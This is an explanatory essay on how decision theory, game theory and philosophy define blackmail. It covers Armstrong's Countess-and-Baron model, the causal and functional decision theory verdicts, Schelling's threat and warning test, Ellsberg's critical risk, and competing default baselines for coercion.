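# Defining blackmail in decision theory: threats, consequences and the problem of the default

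## What blackmail means in decision theory and why a definition is wanted

In decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose, blackmail is an attempt by one party, the threatener, to extract a concession from another, the target, by threatening to harm the target if it refuses. Decision theorists often advise the target to refuse, reasoning that people who refuse attract fewer threats. They also advise agents to accept trades that leave both sides better off. An agent can follow both pieces of advice only if it can tell blackmail from an ordinary offer, and nobody has yet stated a distinction that everyone accepts.

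### The Countess and the Baron

In *The Blackmail Equation*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Armstrong (2010) retells a model that the decision theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky presented at a workshop. The Countess of Rectitude has had an affair with Baron Chastity, who tells her that he will reveal it unless she pays him. Exposure would hurt him as much as it would hurt her.

The table below gives their payoffs, numbers that measure how good each outcome is for each party. The Baron's payoff comes first and the Countess's second.

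| (Baron, Countess) | She pays | She does not pay |
|---|---|---|
| He reveals | (-90, -110) | (-100, -100) |
| He stays silent | (10, -10) | (0, 0) |

Exposure costs each of them 100, and payment moves 10 from her to him. Everything else in the table is addition.

The Countess can either pay or not pay. The Baron moves after her, so he can choose a rule that fixes his reply to each move. Armstrong calls such a rule a tactic. The more general term is policy, a rule that gives an action for every situation an agent might face. The Baron has two possible replies to each of her two moves, so he has four possible tactics.

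| Tactic | If she pays | If she does not | Her better reply | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-blackmail | reveal | silent | not pay | (0, 0) |
| Blabbermouth | reveal | reveal | not pay | (-100, -100) |
| Not-a-word | silent | silent | not pay | (0, 0) |
| Blackmail | silent | reveal | pay | (10, -10) |

Suppose the Countess takes the Baron's tactic as a fixed fact, something she can respond to but not influence. Against the anti-blackmailer, she would lose 110 by paying and nothing by refusing, so she refuses. Against the blabbermouth, the secret comes out either way, so she refuses and saves the 10. Against a Baron who never says a word, she has no reason to pay. Only the blackmail tactic gives her a reason, because she loses 10 by paying and 100 by refusing. The Baron can work this out in advance. His payoffs from the four tactics are 0, -100, 0 and 10 respectively, so he picks blackmail.

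Since she pays, the Baron never has to reveal anything, so the damage he would do to himself does not enter his calculation. Armstrong takes this to an absurd extreme, in which the Baron could also threaten to burn down his own palace and boil himself in tar without changing the result.

Once the Countess has refused, revealing the affair gives the Baron -100 and silence gives him 0. If he were free to choose at that point, he would keep quiet, and a Countess who knew this would not pay. He therefore needs a commitment that credibly fixes his future action, even when that action will be against his interest. The Countess must believe in the commitment, and the Baron must act after her, so that he can react to her and she cannot react to him. One commenter complained that Armstrong had assumed away most of the difficulty, because in practice it is extremely hard to commit credibly to something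 one would clearly rather not do. This is a fair point about real blackmailers, but it does not affect what the model shows about a Baron who has managed to commit.

### A Countess who will not pay

Yudkowsky himself objected to part of the retelling. In the comments under *The Blackmail Equation*, he wrote that the model shows only that a Countess "designed a particular way" is open to blackmail. She could also decide not to pay, whatever the Baron does.

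Against that Countess, Blackmail now gives the Baron -100, because she refuses and he has bound himself to reveal. Blabbermouth also gives him -100. The other two tactics give him 0, and under both he stays silent when she does not pay. If he can predict her refusal, he therefore makes no threat, and she ends up with 0 instead of the paying Countess's -10. The basic argument for refusing blackmail is that a threatener who foresees refusal has no reason to make the threat, even though refusing looks harmful to the victim once the threat has been made.

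The argument assumes that the Baron looks at her policy before he chooses his own, but which of them commits first is disputed. It also assumes that he predicts her policy well. If he misjudges her and commits to the threat anyway, she loses the full 100.

A calculation that is not in Armstrong's post shows how much accuracy the argument needs. Let *d* be the demand and *h* the harm. Suppose that a target whose policy is to pay always receives the threat, and so loses *d*. If a target whose policy is to refuse receives the threat with probability *p*, and the threatener always carries it out, that target loses *p* × *h* on average. Refusing is the better policy when *p* is smaller than *d*/*h*. For the Countess that ratio is 10/100, so she does better as a refuser if the Baron threatens refusers less than one time in ten. The condition is much harder to meet when the demand is small and the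 harm is enormous.

### What the decision theories disagree about

If the letter does arrive, the Countess still has to decide whether to pay. Under causal decision theory, one should choose the act with the best causal consequences from the present moment on. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) gives the slogan "Choose the action with the best causal effect." A Countess who follows this theory reasons that the Baron has already made his threat and that she cannot undo it. If no later blackmailer will hear of her choice, she would lose 10 by paying and 100 by refusing, so she pays.

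Functional decision theory leads to the opposite answer. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) proposes that an agent should treat its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and ask which output would lead to the best result. This matters because other people may be working out the same function. If the Baron has an accurate model of the Countess, his prediction matches her choice, just as two working calculators give the same answer to the same sum. So when she imagines refusing, she should also imagine that the Baron foresaw the refusal. Under updateless decision theory, an older related view, an agent picks the policy that looks best before any particular observation comes in, and follows it whatever it then observes. Yudkowsky and Soares also prefer a version in which the agent chooses whole policies, though the difference does not matter for the blackmail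 case in their paper.

That case, which they call the mechanical blackmail, removes the Baron's difficulty about keeping his word. A blackmailer holds information that incriminates both herself and the target. She has written a program that will publish it, costing each of them $1,000,000, unless the target wires her $1,000 within 24 hours. She cannot stop the program once it is running, and she runs it only if she predicts that the target will pay.

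A causal decision theorist who receives the letter compares losing $1,000 with losing $1,000,000 and pays. The blackmailer can follow this reasoning and so knows that it is safe to send the letter. A functional decision theorist compares a world in which agents like her pay and get letters with one in which they refuse and almost never get them. She refuses, even with the letter in her hand, provided that the blackmailer's error rate is below 0.1%, the ratio of the demand to the harm. Yudkowsky and Soares work through a rate of 0.09%, at which refusing costs $900 on average and paying costs a certain $1,000. They also say that she would pay at a rate of 0.011%, which looks like a slip, because refusing would then cost only $110 on average.

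The two camps are closer than this suggests. A causal decision theorist would commit to refusing if she could do so before the blackmailer predicted her response, because the commitment would cause the blackmailer to leave her alone. Yudkowsky and Soares argue from this that if it is rational to commit to something in advance, it should also be rational to act predictably as though one had committed. The camps still disagree about what an agent should do if she made no commitment and has already received the letter.

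In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz (2018) says you should obviously pay a blackmailer who wants a single dollar to keep a secret that would ruin you, if you are certain never to be in such a position again. People who refuse seldom receive blackmail letters, but he argues that this doesn't help someone who has already received one: "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." He adds that refusers do better only if you also count the times when nobody blackmailed them. Among people who have received the letter, those who pay do far better.

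Schwarz concedes that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises, which seems right. But his example is less damaging to functional decision theory than it looks. If ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000 (he gives no figure), the target should pay the dollar under that theory too, unless the blackmailer threatens refusers less than one time in a million. The two sides still disagree about blackmailers that accurate, but few human blackmailers come close.

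He also describes how changing what an agent wants can make it refuse blackmail while still following causal decision theory. A target with enough pride would rather be ruined along with the blackmailer than submit. For him refusing has the better consequences, and a blackmailer who knows his character will choose another target.

### Why the advice needs a sorting rule

A man who would rather suffer than give in to anybody who names a price will have trouble buying anything, so pride of that sort has to be limited to certain demands. The Countess's policy of refusal needs the same limit, whichever theory recommends it. In the discussion of the Baron, Yudkowsky said the most likely resolution was to "respond to offers, not to threats", and another participant answered that nobody yet had a decision algorithm that did this reliably. Three years later, a commenter on Armstrong's *Duller blackmail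 definitions* (2013) asked why this was more than a question of how to use a word. Armstrong replied that he and others wanted to design decision theories that resist blackmail and can still negotiate, an aim that makes no sense unless blackmail and negotiation differ in a meaningful way.

The Countess cannot tell blackmail from an ordinary offer by looking only at her present choice. In an invented case to compare with Armstrong's, the Baron offers to sell her a vase for 10 that is worth 100 to her and 5 to him. She gains 90 if she buys it and nothing if she declines. In Armstrong's case, which involves the letters, she loses 10 if she pays and 100 if she refuses. Accepting leaves her exactly 90 better off than refusing in both cases, so a causal decision theorist who looks only at the present choice accepts both times and does not need the concept of blackmail. The concept matters to someone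 who is prepared to refuse a deal that would leave her better off, because of how refusing affects the threats and offers she receives, and who therefore needs to know which deals to refuse.

If she treats the letters like the vase, she pays 10 and gives the Baron a reason to threaten her again, perhaps for more. If she treats the vase like the letters, she misses a gain of 90, and sellers who can predict her stop making offers. On these numbers, one mistake about the vase costs her nine times as much as one payment for the letters. If the price were 90 in both cases, giving in to the threat would cost her 90 and missing the purchase would cost her 10. So neither mistake is always the safer one, and refusing when in doubt is a sensible rule only for someone who meets many extortionists and few merchants.

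### The word in ordinary speech and in law

In everyday English, "blackmail" usually means a threat to reveal something damaging, and the broader term is extortion. The Baron's threat fits either word, but a threat to burn down the Countess's house would be blackmail only in the decision theorists' sense. Older usage was also broader. Ginsburg and Shechtman (1993), in *Blackmail*, quote an English statute of 1601 against Scottish raiders, which made it a felony to pay or receive money, corn or cattle, "commonly called black-mail", for protection. The English Theft Act of 1968 does not confine the crime to secrets either, since it covers any "unwarranted demand with menaces". The narrow sense raises a puzzle for lawyers. In Ginsburg and Shechtman's example, a man photographs a temperance advocate drinking whiskey. He may lawfully send the picture to the newspapers or keep it in a drawer, but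 he commits a crime if he asks the drinker for money to keep it there. Yet a key employee may lawfully threaten to quit unless his wages go up, even when his employer most needs him. Westen (2012), in *Why the Paradox of Blackmail Is So Hard to Resolve*, argues that many supposed instances of the puzzle are not real ones, because the threatened act is itself unlawful, if not always criminal. Some real instances remain, such as the threat to publish a celebrity's embarrassing secret. A decision theorist therefore cannot distinguish blackmail from other threats by asking whether the threatened act is legal, since the photographer and the employee both threaten something they have a right to do.

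### What a good definition should do

A definition of blackmail should at least sort the clear cases correctly. In the comments under *Duller blackmail definitions*, Richard Kennaway contrasted a man who has an object for sale at a stated price with a man who says that this is a nice business and it would be a shame if something happened to it. The vase belongs with the first case and the Baron's letters with the second. A formula that reverses this grouping, or treats all the cases alike, would not help the Countess, even if its mathematics were elegant.

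A definition should also rest on facts that the agent could know, or at least estimate, when it has to answer. In the formal version of Armstrong's model, the Baron and the Countess are programs that can read each other's source code, so neither has to guess. But a real target has a letter, a price and some knowledge of the sender's character. She may not know what the sender would have done if he had expected no money from her, or whether he has really bound himself. A definition that depends on these facts may still be correct, but she can apply it only as well as she can guess them, and the threatener has an incentive to mislead her.

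The remaining requirement, which is easy to break without noticing, is that a definition should not assume that refusal is right. If blackmail just means "a demand that one ought to refuse", then "refuse blackmail" is true by definition and gives no guidance, because the Countess would have to know whether to refuse a demand before she could call it blackmail. (Some writers suspect that the ordinary concept has the same flaw, and that blackmail is not a property of the situation at all.) Such a definition would also settle the argument between Schwarz and the functional decision theorists by vocabulary. Schwarz thinks that the man facing the one-dollar demand is being blackmailed and should pay. That view may be mistaken, but a definition should not make it self-contradictory.

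## Threats, warnings, promises and offers: the test of cost to the threatener

Game theorists define a threat by what the threatener would want to do after a refusal, which leaves open whether the target should give in. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, a book on bargaining and deterrence, Schelling (1960) says that a threatener announces an act he would "manifestly prefer not to do" if the occasion for it arose. Someone who announces a harmful act that he would want to carry out anyway after a refusal is giving a warning.

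### Two conditions

Suppose a speaker tells a listener that he will do a certain act if a certain thing happens. When it has happened, he can still either act or refrain. Write *S* for the speaker's payoff at that point and *L* for the listener's. His statement is a threat if both of these conditions hold:

- Harm: *L*(act) < *L*(refrain). The act would leave the listener worse off.
- Cost: *S*(act) < *S*(refrain). The act would leave the speaker worse off too.

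The Baron meets both, since revealing the affair after a refusal would cost him and the Countess 100 each.

A statement is a warning if the harm condition still holds but the cost condition is reversed, so that *S*(act) > *S*(refrain). In Schelling's example, a person who tells a trespasser that he will call the police is giving a warning, because he would have good reason to call them. If he says that he will shoot, he is making a threat.

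A promise keeps the threat's cost condition but reverses its harm condition. The act still costs the speaker, but it helps the listener, *L*(act) > *L*(refrain). Once a borrower has the money, he would rather not repay it, so a lender wants a way to enforce repayment before making the loan. Schelling points out that this is why companies benefit from the "right" to be sued. If the cost condition is also reversed, so that the act benefits both sides, the promise becomes an ordinary offer.

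| | The act would cost the speaker | The act would benefit the speaker |
|---|---|---|
| **It would harm the listener** | threat | warning |
| **It would help the listener** | promise | offer |

The Baron's vase, worth 5 to him and priced at 10, can fall under either heading in the bottom row, depending on when the Countess pays. If they swap vase and money at the same time, he gains 5 by going through with it, so this is an offer. If she pays a week ahead, he already has her 10 and loses 5 by delivering the vase, so she is relying on a promise.

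Straffin's textbook *Game Theory and Strategy* (1993) defines threats and promises by the same two comparisons. Threats and promises often go together, and Schelling gives a game in which neither works alone. In this game, Column moves first and Row replies. Row's payoff is written first.

| (Row, Column) | Column plays I | Column plays II |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays i | (2, 5) | (4, 4) |
| Row plays ii | (1, 1) | (5, 0) |

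If Row makes no threat or promise, he will answer I with i and II with ii. Column foresees this and plays I to get 5 rather than 0, which gives Row 2. Row would like Column to play II. If he only threatens to answer I with ii, Column still plays I, to get 1 rather than 0. If he only promises to answer II with i, Column again plays I, to get 5 rather than 4. If he does both, Column plays II to get 4 rather than 1, and Row also gets 4.

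A kidnapper is in Row's position, since he has to convince the family both that he will kill the prisoner if they refuse and that he will release the prisoner if they pay. The Baron has an easier task, because revealing the affair after the Countess has paid would lower his payoff from 10 to -90. She therefore doesn't need a promise to believe that he will keep quiet.

### How likely punishment has to be

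If carrying out a threat would leave the threatener worse off, the target has a reason to doubt it. Daniel Ellsberg discussed this doubt in a lecture in Boston in March 1959. In the printed version, *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (1968), the victim can resist or comply, and the threatener can accept or punish.

One of Daniel Ellsberg's cases was a bank robbery in December 1958. A "little old lady" passed a teller a note saying she had acid in a glass and two men in the bank, and would throw the acid in his face unless he filled a bag with banknotes. He gave her $3,420. In *Daniel Ellsberg and the science of extortion*, the mathematician Bill Casselman makes up numbers for the victim's losses to show how such a teller might reason.

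| Victim's loss | Threatener accepts | Threatener punishes |
|---|---|---|
| Victim resists | 0 | 100 |
| Victim complies | 20 | 20 |

Let *p* be the probability that the threatener punishes a victim who resists. The victim then loses 100 × *p* on average by resisting, and 20 for certain by complying. These losses are equal when *p* is 1/5, so the victim should resist if they think punishment is less likely than that and comply if they think it is more likely.

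The same reasoning works for any payoffs. Let *a* be the victim's payoff from resisting successfully, *b* the payoff from complying and *c* the payoff from resisting and suffering for it. The victim is indifferent when (1 - *p*) × *a* + *p* × *c* = *b*, which gives *p* = (*a* - *b*)/(*a* - *c*). In *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, Ellsberg (1960) calls a threshold of this form the "critical risk" and applies it to a Soviet government choosing between a first strike and waiting. Waiting is the gamble for that government, as resisting is for the teller.

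For the Countess, who has already received the letter, the critical risk that the Baron will carry out his threat is 10/100, or one in ten. The earlier calculation about policies used the same ratio, but the probability there was the chance that a known refuser would be threatened at all.

The old lady had little reason to do what her note said. The economist Tim Harford, in InvestSMART's *The art of blackmail* (2013), observes that if the teller had refused, she would have done best to take her glass and try another bank, because throwing the acid would only have lengthened her sentence. When the police caught her at a later robbery, the glass held tap water. But the teller may still have had good reason to comply, because the money was not his own. If handing it over was a loss of 1 on Casselman's scale rather than 20, his critical risk was one in a hundred, and it would have been hard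 to be 99 percent sure that a stranger would not throw acid at him.

A threatener therefore tries to push the target's estimate of *p* above the critical risk. Ellsberg lists four ways of doing so:

- binding oneself irrevocably;
- putting up a forfeit, which one loses by backing down;
- leaving the victim unsure what it would be rational for the threatener to do;
- seeming irrational, or, like Hitler, being irrational.

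A larger punishment also lowers the critical risk, though Schelling notes that the threat can fail if the punishment is too terrible for the target to believe.

A real threat need not hurt the target more than the threatener. The game theorists Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa described threats as if it must, but Schelling argued that this makes no difference. A driver can threaten to smash an old car with his own new one, and if the other driver believes him, she will get out of the way. She compares what she would lose by yielding with what she would lose in a crash, and has no reason to consider his losses. Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, also rejects the requirement. Neither the harm condition nor the cost condition compares one person's payoff with another's. This avoids a difficulty, because it is hard to say what it would mean for the Countess's shame to be larger than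 the Baron's.

### Two buyers and two robbers

A company writes to a vendor that it will stop buying next month unless he cuts his prices by 5%. Whether the letter is a warning or a threat depends on facts outside it. Suppose the company pays the vendor $100,000 a year, of which $20,000 is his profit. If it has found another supplier who charges $95,000 for the same goods, switching saves it $5,000, and the letter is a warning. If the cheapest alternative is $104,000, switching would cost it an extra $4,000. The company is then either bluffing or hoping it will never have to choose between paying the extra and backing down, and the letter is a threat.

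The vendor is glad to receive the warning. Without it he would have lost the whole contract, and now he can keep $15,000 of his profit by matching the rival's price. Schelling says a warning benefits both sides because it prevents an outcome that neither wants. A threat usually doesn't help the listener. Schelling remarks that a racketeer cannot sell protection to a customer he never finds at home. Similarly, if the bluffer's letter had been lost, the bluffer would have kept buying at the old price.

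The vendor has only the letter to go on, and both buyers would write the same one, but he can still use Ellsberg's calculation. Giving in would cost him $5,000 and losing the contract would cost him $20,000, so his critical risk is one in four. If he thinks the chance that the company will leave is lower than that, he should hold his price.

The same distinction applies to robbers, but the result is less comfortable. Suppose a robber has broken into a man's house and holds a gun to his head. In one version, the neighbours would hear a shot and could describe her car, so if he refuses, she would rather leave than fire. Her demand is therefore a threat. In the other version, she would gain by shooting him, but only if he refuses. The house is isolated and he has seen her face, so if he refuses and she leaves, he will ring the police at once. If he hands over his valuables, she can tie him up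 and be far away before he gets free, and she has no wish to turn a theft into a murder inquiry.

Under the cost condition, this more dangerous robber is giving a warning. That has some merit, because the man is better off for understanding her. She would have shot him if he could not hear her, and he would be foolish to refuse when she isn't bluffing. But the condition also groups her with the company that has a cheaper supplier, and hardly anybody would do that. It compares only her options after he has refused, when she is already in the house. If she had known beforehand that he would refuse, she might not have broken in.

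### A threatener who changes his own payoffs

A similar difficulty arises whenever a threatener binds himself. Suppose the Baron deposits 150 with a friend, who will keep the money if the Countess refuses to pay and the Baron stays silent. After a refusal, the Baron would lose 150 by staying silent and 100 by revealing, so he would rather reveal. A deposit of 60 would be too small, since he would rather lose 60 than 100, and the Countess could work this out.

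The cost condition no longer holds with 150 at stake. Schelling says in a footnote that when the commitment comes before the announcement, the announcement is "in effect" a warning, because it truthfully reports what the speaker now has reason to do. But a definition of blackmail would be useless to the Countess if it stopped applying to the Baron as soon as he made his threat credible. The natural repair is to use his payoffs from before he committed himself. On those payoffs he would rather keep quiet, so the letter again counts as a threat.

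The repair works if there was an earlier time at which the threatener would have preferred silence. Schelling mentions that a threatener can deliberately give the power to punish to sadists, who will be glad to use it. In that case the test can be applied to the person who appointed them. But some people enjoy doing harm without anyone having arranged it. Suppose a Baron hates the Countess so much that disgracing them both would be worth 5 to him, and he demands 10 to keep quiet. If she refused, he would want to expose her, so under the test his demand is a warning both before and after any commitment. Most people would still call it blackmail, and more wicked than the original Baron's.

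The test also misses a person who would neither lose nor gain by revealing a secret. For him, *S*(act) equals *S*(refrain), so he is making neither a threat nor a warning. Such people may be rare. In the same InvestSMART column, Harford relays the judge Richard Posner's point that a victim whose secret is already out has nothing to lose by going to the police. Revealing the secret therefore usually exposes the blackmailer to some risk, though an anonymous sender might face almost none.

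The definition could include the costless revealer if it required only that the act not benefit the speaker, which replaces < with ≤ in the cost condition. *Factors of extortion scenarios*, an essay on how threats work, does roughly this. In its definition of extortion, carrying out the threat usually costs the threatener something, "or at least does not increase" what she has. Its main example meets the stricter condition, because Alice would lose $500 by pressing a button that destroys Bob's $10,000. She demands $1,000 for not pressing it.

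A drawback of the looser condition is that it can put a buyer who is only shopping around in the same category as Alice. In another invented example, a buyer's current supplier and a rival charge the same price for identical goods. The buyer tells the supplier that he will switch unless he gets a discount. Switching would leave him no better or worse off, but the supplier would lose a customer. The buyer meets the condition if that loss counts as harm, which depends on the default against which one measures it.

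### Refusing a bad offer

Even in its strict form, the test covers some people who are plainly not blackmailers. Suppose two people can share 100 if they agree on a division and will get nothing if they don't. One plans to propose keeping 99, but the other says beforehand that she will reject such an insulting offer. Her refusal would cost him 99 and her 1, so both conditions hold and she has threatened him. Yet she is only declining to help him take nearly everything. Whether refusals like hers differ in principle from blackmail depends on what each side could gain by being known for them, which the cost condition does not measure.

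Respectable institutions also make threats that would hurt them to carry out. A bank may lose money by repossessing a house, and a state may spend more on prosecuting a petty thief than he stole. Schelling counts most of society's threats to prosecute crimes among those that make sense only if a threat may hurt the threatener more than the target. This breadth suits his purpose, since he wanted to know how threats work and did not propose that people should refuse them all. A Countess who used his definition to decide which demands to refuse would defy threats of prosecution too, and would soon be in trouble with the law.

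### The Baron and the newspaper

In a variant of the Baron's story from a forum discussion, a tabloid has offered him $100,000 for the letters. He truthfully tells the Countess this and says that, for the sake of their friendship, she may have them for $50,000, though he hopes she will decline. If she declines, he publishes and gains $100,000, so his statement is a warning combined with an offer to sell at half price. In ordinary speech this is still blackmail, so a definition that excludes it seems too narrow.

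For the purpose of choosing a policy, the Baron with the tabloid offer is different. A policy of refusal protects the Countess from the original Baron, and it would protect her from a Baronet who also has letters but would have to pay to get them published. It does not deter the Baron with the tabloid offer, who would sell to the tabloid even if he had no chance of selling to her. If exposure would cost her $500,000, refusing him saves her $50,000 but loses her $500,000, and a reputation for never paying would only make him go to the tabloid sooner. She should buy the letters and insist on the originals, because a Baron who kept copies would still have a reason to sell them to the tabloid after she paid.

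This seems right about this case, and it suggests that the ordinary word "blackmail" covers demands that a decision theorist should answer in different ways. But the reply works only if the tabloid's money is a reason to publish that the Baron would have had without the Countess. Schelling lists a contract with a third party among the ways to bind oneself. A Baron who would rather keep the affair quiet could sign an agreement to deliver the letters to the tabloid for a token sum, with a ruinous penalty if he fails and a clause that releases him if the Countess pays. Like the original Baron, he would be better off publishing once she had refused, and he could show her a real contract. The difference is that he would not have signed it if he had expected her to refuse.

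## The default: worse off than what?

The harm condition compares two things the Baron could do once the Countess has refused, and he meets it because she would rather he kept quiet. But a shopkeeper who says he will keep a vase unless she pays for it also meets the condition, because she would rather he gave it to her. Most people would say that the Baron threatens to harm her, while the shopkeeper only withholds a benefit. To make that distinction, they need a third outcome, the default, to compare the other two with.

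### A decision tree for blackmail

In 2016 Armstrong drew blackmail as a decision tree with the default in it. The threatener moves first. He can leave the target alone, and then the default happens, or he can make a threat. The target then surrenders or resists. If she resists, he can carry out the threat or relent. Armstrong's conditions concern how the two parties rank these outcomes:

- The threatener likes surrender best, since otherwise the threat would have no point.
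- The target likes surrender less than the default.
- The threatener likes carrying out the threat less than relenting, and also less than the default.
- The target likes the carried-out threat less than the default.

The Baron meets all of them if the default is that he never writes to the Countess and the affair stays secret.

For Armstrong, the last condition distinguishes blackmail from other threats. He describes trade negotiations as a series of threats to walk away, but if the seller walks away, the buyer is usually just back where she started. A target of blackmail is worse off than when she started if the threatener carries out his threat, and she would much prefer that he had been unable to make credible threats.

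As the list stands, though, the last condition adds almost nothing. A target who gives in must think the threatened harm is worse than giving in. If giving in is already worse for her than the default, the harm must be worse than the default too.

The condition has more to do in a case that the list leaves out. The philosopher Hillel Steiner proposed a test in 1975, which *Coercive Offers* sets out and criticises. Let *a* be the target's payoff from complying, *b* her payoff from refusing and *n* her payoff if nobody had made the proposal. Steiner's test gives three orderings:

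- offer: *a* > *b* = *n*
- threat: *n* > *a* > *b*
- "throffer", a mixture of the two: *a* > *n* > *b*

In an invented example of a throffer, a racketeer offers £150,000 for a shop that is worth £100,000 to its owner, and says he will burn it down if the owner won't sell. The owner gains £50,000 by selling, so he prefers surrender to the default, and Armstrong's list does not cover the case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* avoids this by comparing the default only with the branch the target likes less, which here is the fire, so throffers count as threats. That seems the better choice, and it amounts to dropping Armstrong's second condition and keeping his last.

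### One sale, two verdicts

Every version of the test needs a default, and changing the default can reverse the verdict. In *Duller blackmail definitions*, Armstrong asked why a man who owns an object he values at £9, and who commits himself to rejecting low offers for it, is not a blackmailer. Let the buyer value the object at £1,000, and let the seller commit to taking nothing below £990. (The £990 is an invention for this comparison, as are the sums that follow from it.)

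If the buyer pays, she gains £10 and the seller gains £981. If she refuses and he sticks to his word, there is no sale and neither gains anything. If he relents, they might settle halfway between £9 and £1,000, at £504.50, and gain £495.50 each.

| Armstrong's condition | If the default is no dealings | If the default is a sale at £504.50 |
|---|---|---|
| Seller likes surrender best | holds (981 is his highest payoff) | holds (981 is his highest payoff) |
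| Buyer likes surrender less than the default | fails (10 against 0) | holds (10 against 495.50) |
| Seller likes no sale less than relenting | holds (0 against 495.50) | holds (0 against 495.50) |
| Seller likes no sale less than the default | fails (0 against 0) | holds (0 against 495.50) |
| Buyer likes no sale less than the default | fails (0 against 0) | holds (0 against 495.50) |

The object, the price and both parties' preferences are the same in the two columns. The seller is driving a hard bargain if the default is that the two have no dealings, but he meets all of Armstrong's conditions for blackmail if the default is a sale at the halfway price.

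The conditions hold for any default price above £9 and below £990, not just the halfway price. If the default were a sale at £989, a seller who held out for one more pound would still be a blackmailer. The buyer can be a blackmailer too. If she commits to paying no more than £19, the seller gains £10 and she gains £981. With the halfway price as the default, the table is then the same with the names exchanged.

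### Why the payoffs cannot settle it

Utilities have no natural zero, so we can't identify the default by looking for the outcome with a payoff of zero. Utilities represent a person's preferences, and adding 100 to all the Countess's payoffs would not change any choice she makes, even between gambles.

For example, suppose the Baron owns a painting that is worth nothing to him and 200 to the Countess. He could sell it to her for 100, but he tells her he will take no less than 110. The table lists his payoff first.

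| (Baron, Countess) | Letters | Painting |
|---|---|---|
| She pays | (10, -10) | (110, 90) |
| She refuses and he sticks to his word | (-100, -100) | (0, 0) |
| She refuses and he relents | (0, 0) | (100, 100) |

Each payoff for the painting is 100 higher than the corresponding payoff for the letters, so the two tables describe the same preferences. Any formula that uses only these payoffs must give the same result for both, unless it depends on the arbitrary choice of zero point. Yet few people would call the painting case blackmail, while the letters are the standard example of it.

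Oscar Cunningham did something similar in the comments under Armstrong's post. He recast the blackmail as a trade by using publication of the letters as the baseline. Compared with that baseline, the Baron and the Countess each gain 100 if the letters stay secret, so they have 200 to divide, and a payment of 10 leaves her with 90. Cunningham put "gains from the trade" in quotation marks, but his arithmetic is correct.

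The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point about ordinary language: "Your money or your life" could come from a robber or from a pharmaceutical company. The political theorist Russell Hardin writes in *Blackmailing for Mutual Good* (1993) that some blackmail has the same strategic form as ordinary exchange, and that nobody can tell right from wrong by the facts of a case without a value premise. He also describes the tribute that English people near the border once paid to Scottish chieftains. The chieftains were selling a service if they kept other raiders away, but practising extortion if they only held back their own men. A farmer who paid might lose the same cattle and be just as safe either way.

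The chieftains differ in what would have happened without them. This doesn't make the default arbitrary, but we have to look for it outside the choice the target now faces, and there are several places to look.

### The state of things before the approach

In the same discussion under Armstrong's post, Richard Kennaway argued that the default is obvious. He considered it an objective fact, "the state of things before the negotiation". A blackmailer tries to remove that state as an option, whereas a shopkeeper only adds another option. Before the Baron wrote, the Countess had his silence for nothing, but once he has committed himself, she no longer does. If he offers her a vase instead, she can still go home without it.

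Vladimir Nesov replied with the example of a landslide already approaching an uninsured country house. The example becomes a proposal if an engineer offers to divert the landslide for £5,000. If the owner refuses, she will lose a house that was still standing when he made the offer. Kennaway's test therefore gives the absurd result that the engineer is a blackmailer.

The test could instead compare the owner's position with where things were heading before the approach. That accounts for the landslide, since her house was already heading for ruin, but if the Baron decided last week to send his letter, things were already heading for blackmail too. The repaired test must therefore include the landslide in the forecast and leave out the Baron's plan, which requires an answer to Nesov's question about what separates the landslide from the opponent's "decision algorithm". One reason to treat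 them differently is that the landslide would come whether or not the owner could pay anyone, but using that reason makes the test depend on what the threatener would have done anyway.

The test also needs a starting time. Armstrong contrasts an offer to sell you something with an offer to sell you back what the seller stole from you. If a thief takes your vase on Monday and offers on Tuesday to return it for £50, he already has the vase before the negotiation begins, so his offer only adds an option. Measuring from Sunday corrects this, but Armstrong observes that people with a long history of dealings rarely agree on the starting point.

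He challenged Kennaway with a story in which the Baron is about to lose a rare winged sandal to a charity and steps in to keep it so that he can sell it. The Baron still owns the sandal, but he is changing the status quo. Kennaway answered that this was not blackmail because the Countess had never owned the sandal. That may well be right, but Kennaway reached his answer by asking who owned the sandal, which is a different test from asking how things stood before the approach.

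### If the threatener had done nothing

Taking inaction as the default classifies the landslide case correctly. The engineer is making an offer, because the house is lost if he does nothing, whereas the Baron is making a threat, because the affair stays secret if he does nothing. This default also sorts the chieftains correctly, according to whether the raids would go on if they stayed at home.

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt proposed something close to this. A lecture handout, *Coercion* (2026), calls it the "subtraction baseline" because it subtracts the proposer's contribution from the outcome.

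It isn't always clear, however, what counts as doing nothing. In Yudkowsky and Soares's mechanical blackmail, once the blackmailer has started her program, she can do nothing while it ruins the target. Her inaction is harmless only if it begins before she starts the program, so this default must also specify when the inaction begins.

David Zimmerman raised a related problem in 1981. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates his view with an employer who offers a destitute person on an island work for a pittance. The job is better than nothing, so the proposal looks like an offer, but she is destitute only because the employer has been stopping her from building a boat. Zimmerman would compare the job with what she could have had without the employer's interference, which might be a decent living on the mainland. On that comparison, the employer is coercing her.

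It is sensible to count past interference as part of what the threatener did, but this does not help with one of the cases in Robert Nozick's "Coercion", the 1969 essay that started the modern philosophical debate. A passer-by finds a drowning man and proposes to rescue him only if he promises to pay. The passer-by did not push him in or stop anyone else from helping. If the passer-by does nothing, the man dies, so with inaction as the default, even a demand for everything he owns is an offer that leaves him much better off. People who think the passer-by ought to save him for free will disagree that it is an offer.

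### What the target could expect

Nozick compared a proposal with what he called the "normal or natural or expected course of events". Like most philosophers who write about coercion, he used "threat" for a proposal that would leave the target worse off than this if she refused, whether or not carrying it out would also make the threatener worse off. But "normal" and "expected" can refer either to what usually happens or to what ought to happen, and Nozick invented a case in which the two differ.

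A slave owner beats his slave every morning, regardless of what the slave has done. One day he says that he will not beat him tomorrow if and only if the slave does a certain thing. This is an offer compared with the usual course of events, in which the slave would be beaten anyway. But it is a threat compared with the morally required course of events, in which nobody would beat him or own him. Kiener's encyclopedia entry *Coercion* explains that Nozick chose between the two by using the course of events that the target prefers. The slave would rather not be beaten, so the owner's proposal is a threat.

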